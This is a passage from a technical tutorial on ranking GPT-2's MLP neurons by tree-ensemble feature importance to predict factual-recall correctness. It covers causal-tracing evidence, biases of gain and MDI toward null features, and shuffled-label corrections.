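None of these experiments shows that the individual neuron is the right unit of analysis. Meng and colleagues treat the pattern of activations across all 6,400 hidden neurons as one key, which determines what the block adds to the residual stream. A key can identify the Eiffel Tower even if no single neuron does. Ranking neurons one by one assumes that part of the pattern is visible in a few of them.

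### How well the evidence for this site holds up

The size of the effect at the last subject token depends on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the MLP experiment on the largest GPT-2 with 145 pairs of prompts. They corrupted prompts either by adding noise or by swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. When they restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hard to see with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

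They also changed the measure of success from the probability of the correct answer, which Meng and colleagues used, to the *logit difference*. This is the raw score for "Paris" minus the raw score for "Rome" before the language model converts scores into probabilities. The table gives the total MLP effect at the last subject token divided by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
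|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

The last subject token ranks first in three of the four cells, though its lead ranges from large to slight. In the fourth, which uses noise and logit difference, the middle tokens matter more. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapped subjects because noise can put the language model into states that did not occur in training, but they don't claim that the noise results are illusory. Swapping is also the closer comparison for a tree probe, because the rows of its table likewise differ by replacing one real landmark with another.

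The choice of layer is also less certain than it seems from the original peak. Restoring single MLP layers gave only a weak peak, while restoring several together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. Neighbouring layers may work together, so recording only one could miss much of the process.

A language model can also answer correctly without recalling a fact. It may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) examined the 1,209 queries that GPT-2 answers correctly in CounterFact, the dataset behind much of this work. They judged that 510 probably relied on such shortcuts and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the language model to have memorised.

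They therefore built separate datasets for exact recall, shortcuts, guesswork and ordinary text that states no fact. To count as exact recall, an answer had to be correct, appear among the top three predictions for at least five paraphrases, concern a popular subject and show no sign of a known shortcut. In GPT-2 and two Llama 2 models, exact recall again depended on MLP blocks in the middle layers. Guesswork and shortcuts depended more on MLP blocks in late layers at the final token of the prompt.

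The label in the running case mixes these processes. "Correct" covers recalled facts, successful shortcuts and lucky guesses, and "wrong" probably includes many failed guesses. A tree probe at the last subject token might still do well, because a neuron that is active during recall and inactive during guessing would separate many rows. But the trees would be trained to give lucky guesses the same label as recalled facts, and the ranking would depend on how common each process was among the prompts.

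The role of MLP blocks in factual recall may also vary between families of language models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, applied causal tracing to 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token generally had a larger effect than restoring early attention outputs. In Qwen models and DeepSeek models derived from Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect. The researchers conclude that attention contributes more to recall than MLP blocks do in these models.

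Their own freezing test suggests the opposite. They froze the layers where each component's effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared.

| Language model | MLP frozen | Attention frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-2 | 70% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen (1.5B) | 84% | −0.1% |

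Choe and colleagues think the figures for attention are small because information takes other routes when one is blocked. They put more trust in an ablation that set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. Zeroing early attention in the Qwen-based models greatly reduced the share of subject-related tokens.

That drop may occur because zeroing attention leaves the MLP blocks with an incomplete name to look up, since information about "Eiffel" can reach the position of "Tower" only through attention. The drop therefore doesn't show that the facts are stored in attention. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found strong effects of early attention at the last subject token in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and suggested that attention assembles the pieces of the subject's name. Freezing attention there barely changed the results. If Qwen works in the same way, its MLP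 features are still worth ranking. To check, an experimenter can add the attention outputs to the table as extra columns and see whether the trees predict better.

### The predictor: why trees

A tree only uses the order of the values in a column. If every activation of neuron 1 is multiplied by ten, its best threshold moves from 1.15 to 11.5, but the same landmarks fall on each side and the gain stays the same. This is useful because typical activations can differ widely between neurons. Linear probes usually penalise large weights, so scale affects them. If a column's values are ten times larger, the probe needs only a tenth of the weight, and a penalty on squared weights falls to a hundredth.

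Trees can also represent thresholds and interactions without preparing the data. A neuron may matter only when it is active, or only within a middle range of activation, which a tree can represent with two splits. In the A/B example, the language model was correct when the two neurons were both on or both off, and a tree of depth two learned this rule exactly. Finally, fitting a tree selects which neurons to use and leaves most of a layer's neurons unused.

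These advantages matter only if trees predict well from MLP features. Researchers tested this on a grammatical task with DistilBERT, a small language model with six layers. They trained 42 probes to recognise 32 grammatical roles, such as subject and object, from the activations at each word. They used 3,176 English sentences for training and 1,035 for testing. Half the probes took the output vector of the fifth layer as input. The other half took the same vector multiplied by the W_in matrix of the fourth layer's MLP block, which gives one value per hidden neuron.

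Boosted trees on the neuron columns made fewer errors than logistic regression on the output vector. The largest significant relative reductions in error rate ranged from 9% to 54% across subsets of roles. The advantage was greatest on medium-sized datasets for roles where logistic regression did poorly. Each figure is for the best variant of boosted trees in that subset, so a single variant chosen in advance would probably do worse.

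The columns in this experiment were computed by combining matrices from different layers, leaving out the function g because including it lowered accuracy. The language model never computes these values, so they are not neuron activations. The result supports using the directions in W_in as columns, but it is weaker evidence for using the recorded activations in the running case.

The most successful ensembles were shallow, with one or two levels per tree. A tree with a single split can't represent an interaction, so much of the advantage seems to have come from thresholds and the choice of columns. Shallow trees also make total gain easier to interpret because, with one split per tree, a neuron's gain can't depend on an earlier split in the same tree. The drawback is that neurons like B in the A/B example get no gain.

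Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, used trees for a task closer to the running case. They trained random forests to predict whether six language models would answer factual questions correctly. The columns were the coordinates of the residual stream in a single layer, taken as the language model produced the first token of its answer. By then it had read the whole question. On 6,557 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, the best layer of each model gave these results:

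| Language model | Accuracy of always predicting the commoner label | Accuracy of the forest | AUROC of the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 69.9% | 75.9% | 0.647 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 59.1% | 67.9% | 0.631 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 62.1% | 70.2% | 0.647 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 73.5% | 78.5% | 0.616 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.7% | 78.2% | 0.774 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56.5% | 74.9% | 0.735 |

The accuracies are close to the 75% that Liu and colleagues highlight, but much of that figure reflects how often the language models are right. For Gemma 2 9B, the forest had the highest accuracy in the table and the lowest AUROC, so it was not very good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

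The forests did better when Liu and colleagues converted the vectors in each layer into next-token probabilities and used a few summary numbers, such as entropy, as the columns. With these summaries from all layers, the AUROC for LLaMA 2 13B rose from 0.631 to 0.847. Trees may be poor at combining a signal that is spread over thousands of coordinates. Residual-stream coordinates are especially hard because nothing like g makes them individually meaningful, and forests could do better with MLP neurons.

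Liu and colleagues also compared forests trained with and without rescaling each coordinate to a common mean and spread, and performance was virtually identical. Rescaling leaves the order of the rows unchanged, so the robustness to activation size that they describe follows from using trees.

Another of their measures supports the use of MLP features for factual questions. It compares the next-token probabilities implied by the residual stream before and after each MLP block to measure how much the block changes the prediction. Forests trained on this measure alone reached AUROCs of 0.715 to 0.768 on TriviaQA, but scored close to chance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, at 0.537 to 0.555. How well MLP activity predicts correctness may therefore depend on the form of the question.

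Their only ranking by impurity-based importance covered the summary columns, not the raw coordinates. Entropy and cross-entropy in the final layer ranked first for all six models. The ranking shows that the language model's final uncertainty is informative, but it does not identify any neurons.

### The score: total gain or a sparse linear probe

Total gain comes free with training and credits a neuron for both strong and repeated use. The main alternative for picking out neurons is a *sparse linear probe*. It predicts the label from a weighted sum of activations, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. With x_ij as the activation of neuron j on prompt i, training minimises

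Σ over prompts of loss(y_i, b + Σ_j w_j x_ij) + α Σ_j |w_j|

The first term is the logistic loss, and b is a constant. A larger α leaves fewer neurons with a non-zero weight. After rescaling the columns to the same spread, the experimenter ranks the neurons by the size of their weights. Another version fixes the number of neurons, k, and looks for the k neurons that together predict best. Plotting accuracy against k shows how concentrated the information is. If ten neurons predict as accurately as the whole layer, a short list of neurons fairly describes what the probe needs.

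On the eight landmarks, the two approaches agree. The linear rule

neuron 1 + 1.2 × neuron 2 > 1.6

separates the correct answers from the wrong ones, so a linear probe needs the same two neurons as the tree. On the A/B prompts they disagree. B is equally common among correct and wrong answers at the root, and a logistic regression on both neurons gives it a weight of exactly zero. The probe then relies on A and classifies six of the eight prompts correctly. The depth-two tree gets all eight right, and B has the highest total gain.

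The linear probe has two advantages over the tree ensemble. The sign of a weight shows whether higher activation goes with correct or wrong answers, which total gain does not record. The probe can also add up weak evidence from hundreds of neurons in one step. Trees need many splits to approximate that sum, and each split leaves fewer rows for the next. If correctness depends on a direction spread across a layer, the linear probe will probably predict better, and a list of top neurons from either method will leave out much of the signal.

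An experimenter can compare the total-gain ranking with a linear probe's ranking by taking the top 20 neurons from each, training the same kind of predictor on each set and testing it on held-out prompts. It helps to try both a linear predictor and a small tree ensemble, since each may do better with neurons chosen by its own kind of probe. If the linear probe predicts just as well with as few neurons, it is the simpler choice. Total gain is more useful when the trees predict clearly better on held-out prompts, because its ranking then includes neurons whose thresholds or interactions a weighted sum would miss.

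### From prompts to a ranked list

The following procedure combines steps that researchers have used separately. The figures are for the largest GPT-2 and 1,200 landmarks.

1. Choose one relation and put the subject first in every prompt, as in "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". With several relations, the same landmark would produce identical rows with different labels. The words before the subject can change the activations, so keep them the same. Meng and colleagues instead averaged each subject's activations over 50 random openings of two to ten tokens.

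2. Run the language model on each prompt and label its answer. Accept alternative names for the same city. Liu and colleagues used exact matching first and asked another language model, GPT-4o, to judge the answers that failed. Repeating each question in several paraphrases, as Saynova and colleagues did, helps to separate stable answers from guesses.

3. Locate the last subject token in the full prompt. Splitting the name into tokens on its own is risky, because a language model may divide it differently at the start of a text and after a space.

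4. Record the hidden neurons at that token, after the function g. All 48 layers give 307,200 columns, or about 1.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The peak in causal tracing and the early MLP blocks in the three-step account both lie in the lower half of the model, so layers 1 to 24 are a reasonable start, with 153,600 columns. Keep the layer and index of each neuron with its column.

5. Divide the landmarks into training, validation and test sets. If a landmark appears in more than one prompt, keep all its rows in the same set. Otherwise the trees can recognise a landmark from training and appear to predict the language model's behaviour on new ones.

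6. Train the tree ensemble without rescaling the columns. Start with shallow trees, and stop adding trees when the loss on the validation set no longer falls.

7. Measure AUROC on the test set and compare it with simple predictors that never see the activations. The number of Wikipedia page views is a good candidate for landmarks, since the top neurons may only be measuring fame.

8. Request the total gain explicitly, give unused neurons a zero and sort the list. Publish the library, its version and its settings with the ranking, along with the layers recorded and the test AUROC.

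## Why uninformative features receive gain

A ranking by total gain usually includes some null features, such as neurons whose activations are unrelated to whether the language model answers correctly. These features receive gain because of how the algorithm grows the trees, so a null neuron can rank high whatever it does inside the language model. The algorithm measures a split's gain on the same prompts it used to choose the split, and nearly every split lowers the loss on those prompts. It also keeps the best of millions of possible splits, and the best of millions of chance results can look like a real effect.

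### Almost any split lowers the training loss

Suppose we divide 1,000 landmarks by whether their names have an even number of letters. This should not predict whether the language model answers correctly, but the two groups will rarely have exactly the same share of correct answers. One might have 61% and the other 59%. A tree that predicts each group's share fits these 1,000 labels slightly better than a tree that predicts 60% for every landmark.

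Zhang and colleagues prove that, without the penalties λ and γ, the gain from a split on any feature is never negative. Before a split, the tree gives every prompt in the node the single value w that minimises their total loss. After the split, it can choose a separate value for each group. Using w for both groups would leave the loss unchanged, so the best pair of values cannot increase the loss. The gain is zero only if both groups have the same best value (G_L/H_L = G_R/H_R), which rarely happens with real data.

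When λ is above zero, a useless split can have a slightly negative gain because the penalty applies to two leaves instead of one. XGBoost rejects such splits, so all stored gains are positive, and a neuron's total includes no negative gains to offset the positive ones that arise by chance.

Squared error makes it easy to work out how large a chance gain is on average. Splitting n prompts into groups of n_L and n_R reduces the sum of squared errors by

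(n_L n_R / n) × (mean of left group − mean of right group)²

On a null feature, the two group means differ only because of noise. If the noise has variance σ², the squared difference averages σ²(1/n_L + 1/n_R), which equals σ² n/(n_L n_R). The gain multiplies this by n_L n_R/n, so the group sizes cancel, leaving σ². A fixed split on a null feature therefore reduces the sum of squared errors by σ² on average, wherever the threshold lies and however many prompts the node contains. Zhang and colleagues write this as σ²/(2n) because their gain includes a factor of ½ and divides by the number of training examples.

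The logistic loss gives a similar rule. In the first boosted tree, if the starting probability equals the share of correct answers, a fixed null split has an average gain of ½. XGBoost leaves out the factor ½, so it would store a gain of about 1.

Bootstrap sampling roughly doubles the gain that uninformative features receive in a random forest. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) generated labels that were independent of every column and tested for an association. The p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, but shifted towards zero after bootstrapping. Drawing rows with replacement repeats some prompts two or three times, which exaggerates any accidental difference between groups. A split chosen in advance on an uninformative feature then has a gain of about twice the noise variance, instead of about equal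 to it. Sampling without replacement avoids this.

### The best of 10,000 null neurons

In a node of 1,000 prompts, the squared errors add up to about 1,000 noise variances, so removing one of them is negligible. But the algorithm compares thousands of neurons. Take 10,000 independent null neurons and give each a single fixed threshold. Each neuron's reduction, divided by σ², follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. One neuron in 10,000 exceeds 15.1 by luck, so the best of the 10,000 removes about 15 noise variances. (Its average is slightly higher, about 16.)

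That is about 1.5% of the variance in a node of 1,000 prompts. In a node of 50 it is about 27%, slightly less than 15/50 because the chi-squared approximation overestimates the reduction for so few prompts. If half the answers are correct and the threshold divides the prompts evenly, a reduction of 1.5% means that one group has 56% correct answers and the other 44%. A reduction of 27% means 19 correct answers out of 25 in one group and 6 out of 25 in the other, which would make the neuron look like a good predictor to anyone who saw only that split.

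The largest reduction that occurs by chance grows slowly as neurons are added, roughly as twice the logarithm of their number. This reduction is about 14 noise variances for the 6,400 neurons in one layer of the largest GPT-2 and about 20 for the 153,600 neurons in 24 layers. Real neurons are correlated, so they provide fewer independent chances than there are neurons.

Searching over thresholds has a larger effect. A neuron with 1,000 distinct activations has 999 possible thresholds, although neighbouring thresholds split the prompts in almost the same way. By a standard approximation, trying every threshold in the middle 80% of the values, instead of a single fixed one, makes an uninformative neuron about 30 times as likely to reduce the squared error by 15 noise variances by chance. With 10,000 uninformative neurons, the search raises the largest reduction from about 15 noise variances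 to about 22.

### Small nodes and deep trees

The reduction expected by chance from a fixed split is one noise variance, however small the node, so deep trees with many small nodes fit a lot of noise. The table shows a tree with six levels of splits, grown on 1,000 prompts whose labels no neuron predicts. Each split divides its node in half and uses the best of 10,000 null neurons, each with one threshold.

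| Level | Prompts per node | Share of the node's variance removed | Share of the original variance removed at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 500 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 250 | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 125 | 11.6% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 62 | 22% | 18% |
| 6 | 31 | 41% | 25% |

The 63 splits remove about 64% of the variance, although the tree would be useless on new prompts. MDI's weighting by node size does not prevent this, because the 32 small nodes at the lowest level together contain all the prompts.

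Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, point out the extreme case. If every feature is null and the tree grows until its leaves are pure, the features' MDI values add up to the entire variance of the labels. More generally, they prove that the expected MDI of all null features together is at most

C × d × log(n p) / m

where d is the maximum depth, n the number of rows, p the number of columns, m the minimum number of rows in a leaf, and C an unknown constant. Doubling the minimum leaf size halves this bound. For 1,200 prompts, going from 6,400 columns to 153,600 raises it by only 20%. The proof counts how many different groups of rows a tree can isolate, since each group is another chance for noise to look like a pattern. It assumes that the null features are independent of each other and of the informative ones, which is unrealistic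 for neurons.

Li and colleagues expect the null features' MDI to be very small if leaves have more than √n rows, even when there are many columns. That seems optimistic for 10,000 null neurons and 1,000 prompts. In the table, the first five levels of splits remove 38% of the variance, even though the resulting leaves still hold about 31 prompts each, close to √1,000.

*Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (Zhou and Hooker, 2020) shows how much tree depth can affect the ranking. Zhou and Hooker simulated 1,000 rows with ten columns, of which only a binary one was informative. The label was positive with probability 0.55 for one value of that column and 0.45 for the other. Over 100 repetitions with random forests of depth 3, the informative column ranked 4.1 on average by MDI. At depth 10 its average rank was 10.0, so it came last every time.

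Boosted trees are usually shallower, but late trees that fit noise add to the gain of null neurons in the same way.

### Features with many distinct values

Some null features receive more chance gain than others, because a feature that divides the rows in more ways has more chances to match the noise. Strobl and colleagues tested this with 120 rows, a yes-or-no label and five columns, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. In 1,000 simulated datasets with no informative columns, the mean Gini importance (another name for MDI) was much higher for the continuous column and those with many categories.

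They then made the two-category column informative, so that the label was positive with probability 0.3 in one category and 0.7 in the other. MDI still failed to identify the column, whose mean MDI was only slightly higher than when it had been null. Splitting on null columns also made the trees' predictions worse. The standard forest misclassified 40% of new rows, while a forest that chose columns without bias misclassified 34%. Always predicting the more likely label in each category would misclassify 30%.

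Zhou and Hooker repeated the null experiment with 1,000 rows and forests of depth 5. All five null columns received positive importance, and categorical columns received more importance the more categories they had. When they made the two-category column predict a yes-or-no label, it ranked first on average only when its correlation with the label exceeded about 0.2.

The bias toward features with many categories also affects boosting. In *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection*, Adler and Painsky (2021) used data with 6,000 rows, one numerical column and categorical columns with 10, 20, 50 and 100 categories. When no column was informative, the columns with 50 and 100 categories together received almost 90% of the total gain in both LightGBM and a standard boosting implementation. When the 10-category column was informative, it received only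 42% of the gain in LightGBM and 37% in the standard implementation.

These results exaggerate the problem for neurons, because activations are ordered numbers rather than categories. In Strobl and colleagues' forests, a split could divide a column's categories into any two groups, which gives 524,287 possible splits for 20 categories. Zhou and Hooker turned each category into a separate yes-or-no column and added up the importances, so the score of a 20-category column combined the chance gains of 20 columns. Boosting libraries such as LightGBM sort the categories by their average label before looking for a threshold, so the order already fits the noise. The order of numerical values doesn't depend on the labels, which helps explain why Adler and Painsky's numerical column received little gain despite its many distinct values.

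Ordered columns can still receive misleading gain. In a small simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a binary column raised the label by 0.1, against noise with a standard deviation of 1, while a six-category column and a continuous column had no effect. Over 1,000 repetitions, both uninformative columns tended to receive more gain than the binary one.

### Dense neurons and sparse dictionary units

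GPT-2's activation function rarely outputs an exact zero, so nearly every prompt gives a neuron a different activation. If all the columns come from such neurons, they offer about the same number of thresholds, so no null neuron has a large advantage over another. Chance gain remains, but it is spread more evenly. Zhou and Hooker saw a similar difference on real data. When they added a column of random numbers to house-price data, where most columns were continuous, it outranked only a few real columns. In census data, where most columns were categorical or mostly zero, a random column ranked third of 14.

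The census data is a better guide to tables that mix neurons with units from a sparse dictionary. A unit that is non-zero for 12 of 1,200 prompts has at most 12 useful thresholds, each separating 12 or fewer prompts from the rest. Rare genetic variants are closely similar, since most people don't carry them. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) describes how impurity-based importance favours common variants over rare ones, even when none has any effect.

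Sparse units gain less by chance, but an informative sparse unit can also gain only a limited amount from one split. If half of the language model's answers are correct and λ is 0, a split that separates k prompts with identical labels from the rest has a stored gain of about k in the first XGBoost tree. A unit that is active on 12 prompts, all answered correctly, therefore gains about 12. The best of 10,000 dense null neurons gains 15 or more, so the algorithm would choose the null neuron.

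Twelve prompts are weak evidence about the sparse unit. Among 10,000 null units that are each active on 12 prompts, about five would have identical labels on all 12 by chance. Collecting more prompts on which the unit is active would help more than changing the score. Further down the tree, the 12 prompts are spread over several nodes, and with the default `min_child_weight`, XGBoost cannot split on the unit in a node that contains fewer than four of them.

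### Measuring gain on held-out prompts

Uninformative features still receive positive gain on average if we keep the trees but recalculate each split's gain, with new leaf values, on prompts not used in training. This removes the selection effect, but the theorem still applies, and a null split reduces the held-out loss by one noise variance on average.

On held-out prompts, a null split has a negative expected gain if the leaf values stay as they were in training. The two leaves predict different values although the true averages are equal, so the split makes predictions worse. For squared error and an equal number of prompts, the split increases the error by as much, on average, as it reduced it in training. A null neuron that reduced the training error by 15 noise variances increases the held-out error by about 15, so it ranks below neurons that the trees never used.

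Zhou and Hooker use this symmetry to correct MDI for numerical labels. They add each split's decrease in impurity on the training rows to its decrease on the held-out rows, and for a null feature the expected sum is zero. For a yes-or-no label they instead redefine the impurity of a node as

1 − q q′ − (1 − q)(1 − q′)

where q is the share of correct answers among the node's training prompts and q′ the share among its held-out prompts. If q and q′ are equal, this is the usual Gini impurity. In the ten-column experiment, the correction improved the informative column's average rank from 4.1 to 1.4 at depth 3 and from 10.0 to 1.7 at depth 10. In a random forest, the held-out rows for each tree can be those missing from its bootstrap sample, called *out-of-bag* rows.

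Zhang and colleagues' *unbiased gain* applies a similar idea to boosting. Without the factor 1/n, the gain of a split becomes

½[G_L × G′_L/H′_L + G_R × G′_R/H′_R − G × G′/H′]

The sums G come from the training prompts, and G′ and H′ come from held-out prompts. The first two terms are positive if the held-out errors point in the same direction as the training errors in both groups, and negative if they point the other way. For a null feature, the ratio G′/H′ has the same expected value c in both groups and in the parent. The expected gain is then ½c(G_L + G_R − G), which is zero because G = G_L + G_R. The expected value of a ratio can depend on the number of prompts, so Zhang and colleagues draw the same number of prompts at random from each group and from the parent.

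Li and colleagues correct MDI for random forests by rewriting it. For each prompt, they follow its path through a tree and add up the changes in the predicted average at every split on feature j. Call this sum f_j. The MDI of feature j in that tree, with variance as the impurity, is the average over the training prompts of

f_j × label

In the A/B example, the split on A moves the predicted average from 0.5 to 0.75 when A is on and to 0.25 when it is off, so f_A is +0.25 or −0.25. Of the four correct answers, three have A on and one has it off. Adding f_A over these four answers and dividing by all eight prompts gives (3 × 0.25 − 0.25)/8 = 0.0625. This is half of A's Gini value of 0.125, because the variance of a yes-or-no label is half its Gini impurity. The same calculation for B gives 0.1875, again half its Gini value.

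The f_j values add up to zero over the training prompts, so this average is the covariance between feature j's contribution and the label. Ordinary MDI is biased because it uses the same prompts to build f_j and to calculate the covariance. Li and colleagues' measure, *MDI-oob*, calculates the covariance on out-of-bag prompts instead. In their simulations and genomic data, it often separated informative from null features better than other importance measures, with an AUC 5% to 10% higher. Zhou and Hooker object that MDI-oob reduces the bias without removing it, and Zhang and colleagues agree.

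None of these corrections is enough to make a ranking of thousands of neurons reliable. Even if the expected gain of a null neuron is zero, about half of the null neurons will score above zero in any one experiment, and the highest of them may rank near the top. The estimates are also noisy in small nodes. If an experimenter trains on 960 landmarks and holds out 240, a node with 50 training prompts will have only about 12 held-out ones, and the smaller side of a split may have three. Zhang and colleagues found that unbiased gain selected better features on average than ordinary gain on 14 datasets, but they excluded datasets that, like the running case, have more columns than rows.

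The correction does not change the trees. If a split used a null neuron instead of an informative one, the correction can lower the null neuron's score, but it does not give the informative neuron the gain it would have had.

### Changing how the trees choose neurons

Other methods address this by changing how the algorithm chooses splits. At each node, *cforest*, the unbiased forest in Strobl and colleagues' experiments, tests every column for an association with the label and splits on the one with the smallest p-value. The p-value accounts for how many categories a column has, so columns with many categories no longer have an advantage. Bootstrapping brings some of the bias back, so Strobl and colleagues recommend sampling rows without replacement.

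Adler and Painsky make a similar change to boosting. They divide the rows in a node into five parts, find a column's best split on four of them and test that split on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used for testing. The algorithm splits on the column with the best average result and stops if no column improves the prediction. In their simulation, the informative column's share of the gain rose to 99.5%, and when every column was uninformative, none received any gain.

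But their simulation had only five columns. With 6,400 neurons, some null ones will do well on all five parts by luck, and the algorithm will still choose the best. Zhang and colleagues' own boosting algorithm guards against this by using one part of the data to find each column's best split, another to choose among the columns, and a third to decide whether to split at all. They got the best results with three equal parts, which would leave only 400 of 1,200 landmarks for finding the splits.

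### Comparing neurons with shuffled copies

An experimenter can also measure how much chance gain a comparable null feature receives. Nembrini and colleagues build on an earlier method that adds a shuffled copy of every column to the table. Each copy has the same values as the original, including the same number of zeros, but no relation to the labels. The corrected score is the original's importance minus the copy's, so a sparse unit is compared with an equally sparse null unit.

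The earlier method doubles the size of the table and repeats the training many times (300 in the original experiments on real data). The method of Nembrini and colleagues trains only one random forest. At each split, the algorithm draws candidate columns from both the originals and the copies. It adds the decrease in impurity to a feature's score if it splits on the original column and subtracts it if it splits on the copy. Uninformative features then have scores spread symmetrically around zero, so the negative scores show how large positive scores can be by chance.

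### The shuffled-label test

Shuffling the labels instead of the columns works with any tree ensemble, including XGBoost. Altmann and colleagues proposed this test in 2010. *Exploratory integration of near-infrared spectroscopy with clinical data*, a study on detecting hepatitis C in blood samples, uses a modified version with Gini importance. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with every neuron but preserves the activations and the correlations between neurons. Training on the shuffled table shows how much gain each neuron gets when the labels are unrelated to the activations.

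For the running case, the procedure is:

1. Train the ensemble on the real labels and record the total gain of each neuron, with zero for unused ones. Keep the raw totals, because shares add up to 1 even when the trees have learned only noise.

2. Shuffle the labels among the training landmarks. This keeps the number of correct answers the same. If a landmark has several rows, move its labels together.

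3. Train a new ensemble with the same settings and the same number of trees. Turn off early stopping, since the validation loss would probably stop falling after a few trees and the chance gains would look too small.

4. Record the total gain of every neuron and the largest total in this run.

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 199 shuffled runs.

6. Sort the 199 largest totals. A neuron passes if its total gain with the real labels is above the tenth-highest of them. If no neuron were informative, the chance that any would pass is about 5%.

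The more familiar approach gives each neuron its own p-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled runs in which it had at least as much gain as with the real labels, divided by 200. This works badly with thousands of neurons. An ensemble of 100 trees with three splits each can use at most 300 of 6,400 neurons, so a typical null neuron has zero gain in at least 95% of the shuffled runs. Any gain with the real labels would then give it a p-value of about 0.05 or less. The ensemble may happen to use up to 300 null neurons, and most of them could therefore pass.

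Comparing every neuron with the largest chance total avoids this, but it can be too strict for sparse units, because the largest totals will usually come from dense neurons. If the table contains both, it is better to use a separate maximum for each kind. The test is also conservative for weakly informative neurons, because with real labels the strongest neurons correct many of the errors and leave less gain for later trees, while in the shuffled runs the errors remain large.

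Nembrini and colleagues consider such tests infeasible for large genetic datasets because every shuffle requires a new forest. One of their datasets had 380,157 columns. One layer of GPT-2 has 6,400 columns, so fitting 200 shallow ensembles should be manageable, although using 24 layers would make each run take about 24 times as long.

A neuron that passes has more gain than chance fitting explains, but it may still be correlated with something else that predicts the answers, such as the landmark's fame. The experimenter can test for this by sorting the landmarks by Wikipedia page views, dividing them into ten equal groups and shuffling the labels only within each group. Famous landmarks still have more correct answers after this shuffle, so a neuron that only measures fame gets much of its usual gain with the shuffled labels, and its gain with the real labels should no longer stand out.

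## How gain is divided among correlated and interacting features

When several neurons carry the same information about the language model's answers, the trees may divide the gain among them or give nearly all of it to one. When two neurons are informative only as a pair, the order of the splits determines which one receives the gain. A neuron's total gain therefore depends on the other columns in the table as well as on what the neuron predicts.

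### What MDI measures with unlimited data

In work first published with colleagues in 2013, Louppe derives an exact meaning for the random-forest version of the score under ideal conditions. He measures impurity by *entropy*, the uncertainty about the label in bits. A label that is "correct" for half the prompts and "wrong" for the other half has an entropy of 1 bit. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing feature X reduces the uncertainty about label Y. I(X; Y | B) is the average reduction from learning X when the features in a set B are already known.

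The theorem concerns *fully randomised* trees. At each node, the algorithm ignores the labels, picks a feature at random from those not yet used on the branch, and creates one child for each of its values. It stops only when the branch has used all p features. With discrete features, infinitely many trees and infinitely many training rows, the MDI of feature j is

MDI(j) = Σ over sets B of other features [k! (p − k − 1)! / p!] × I(X_j; Y | B)

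where k is the number of features in B. The factor in brackets is the probability that, in a random ordering of the features, exactly those in B come before feature j. MDI is therefore the average information that a feature adds over every order in which a branch could test the features. With only two features, the formula reduces to

MDI(1) = ½ I(X_1; Y) + ½ I(X_1; Y | X_2)

The MDI values of all the features add up to I(X_1, …, X_p; Y), the information the features jointly hold about the label. A feature scores zero only if it is irrelevant, meaning it adds no information alone or in combination with any others. Irrelevant features don't change the scores of the rest. Louppe extends the formula to Gini impurity and variance by replacing mutual information with the corresponding decrease in impurity.

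The running example meets none of these conditions. Its activations are continuous, there are about 1,200 landmarks, each split has two children, and the trees search for the best split instead of drawing a feature at random. With so few landmarks, even null features receive gain.

Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, comes closer to practice by studying ordinary random forests, which do search for the best split. He assumes a numerical target that is a sum of separate contributions plus noise,

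Y = m_1(X_1) + … + m_p(X_p) + noise

with inputs that are independent of one another. As the data grow, the MDI of feature j then approaches the variance of m_j(X_j). If one neuron's contribution has four times the variance of another's, its MDI will be four times as high. The order of the splits doesn't matter because a split on one neuron leaves the contributions of the others intact. Scornet warns against trees with a single row in each leaf, which give inaccurate importances.

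His proof doesn't extend directly to yes-or-no labels. It would apply to a numerical target, such as the log-probability that the language model assigns to the right city, if the neurons were independent and their contributions were additive.

### Ten copies of one neuron

Suppose the label records whether the language model's answer is correct and whether it is a bare name or a full sentence. All four combinations are equally common, so the label holds 2 bits. Ten neurons are exact copies of one another, on when the answer will be correct and off when it will be wrong, so each carries all of the first bit. An eleventh neuron predicts the form of the answer but is wrong on 11% of prompts, so it carries only about 0.5 bit.

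The eleven neurons, ten copies and one noisy neuron, jointly carry 1.5 bits. In fully randomised trees, the noisy neuron adds its 0.5 bit wherever it appears. A copy adds 1 bit if it is the first copy on its branch and nothing otherwise, so by symmetry each copy receives 0.1 bit.

| Neuron | MDI in fully randomised trees |
|---|---|
| Each of the ten copies | 0.1 bit |
| All ten copies together | 1 bit |
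| Noisy neuron | 0.5 bit |

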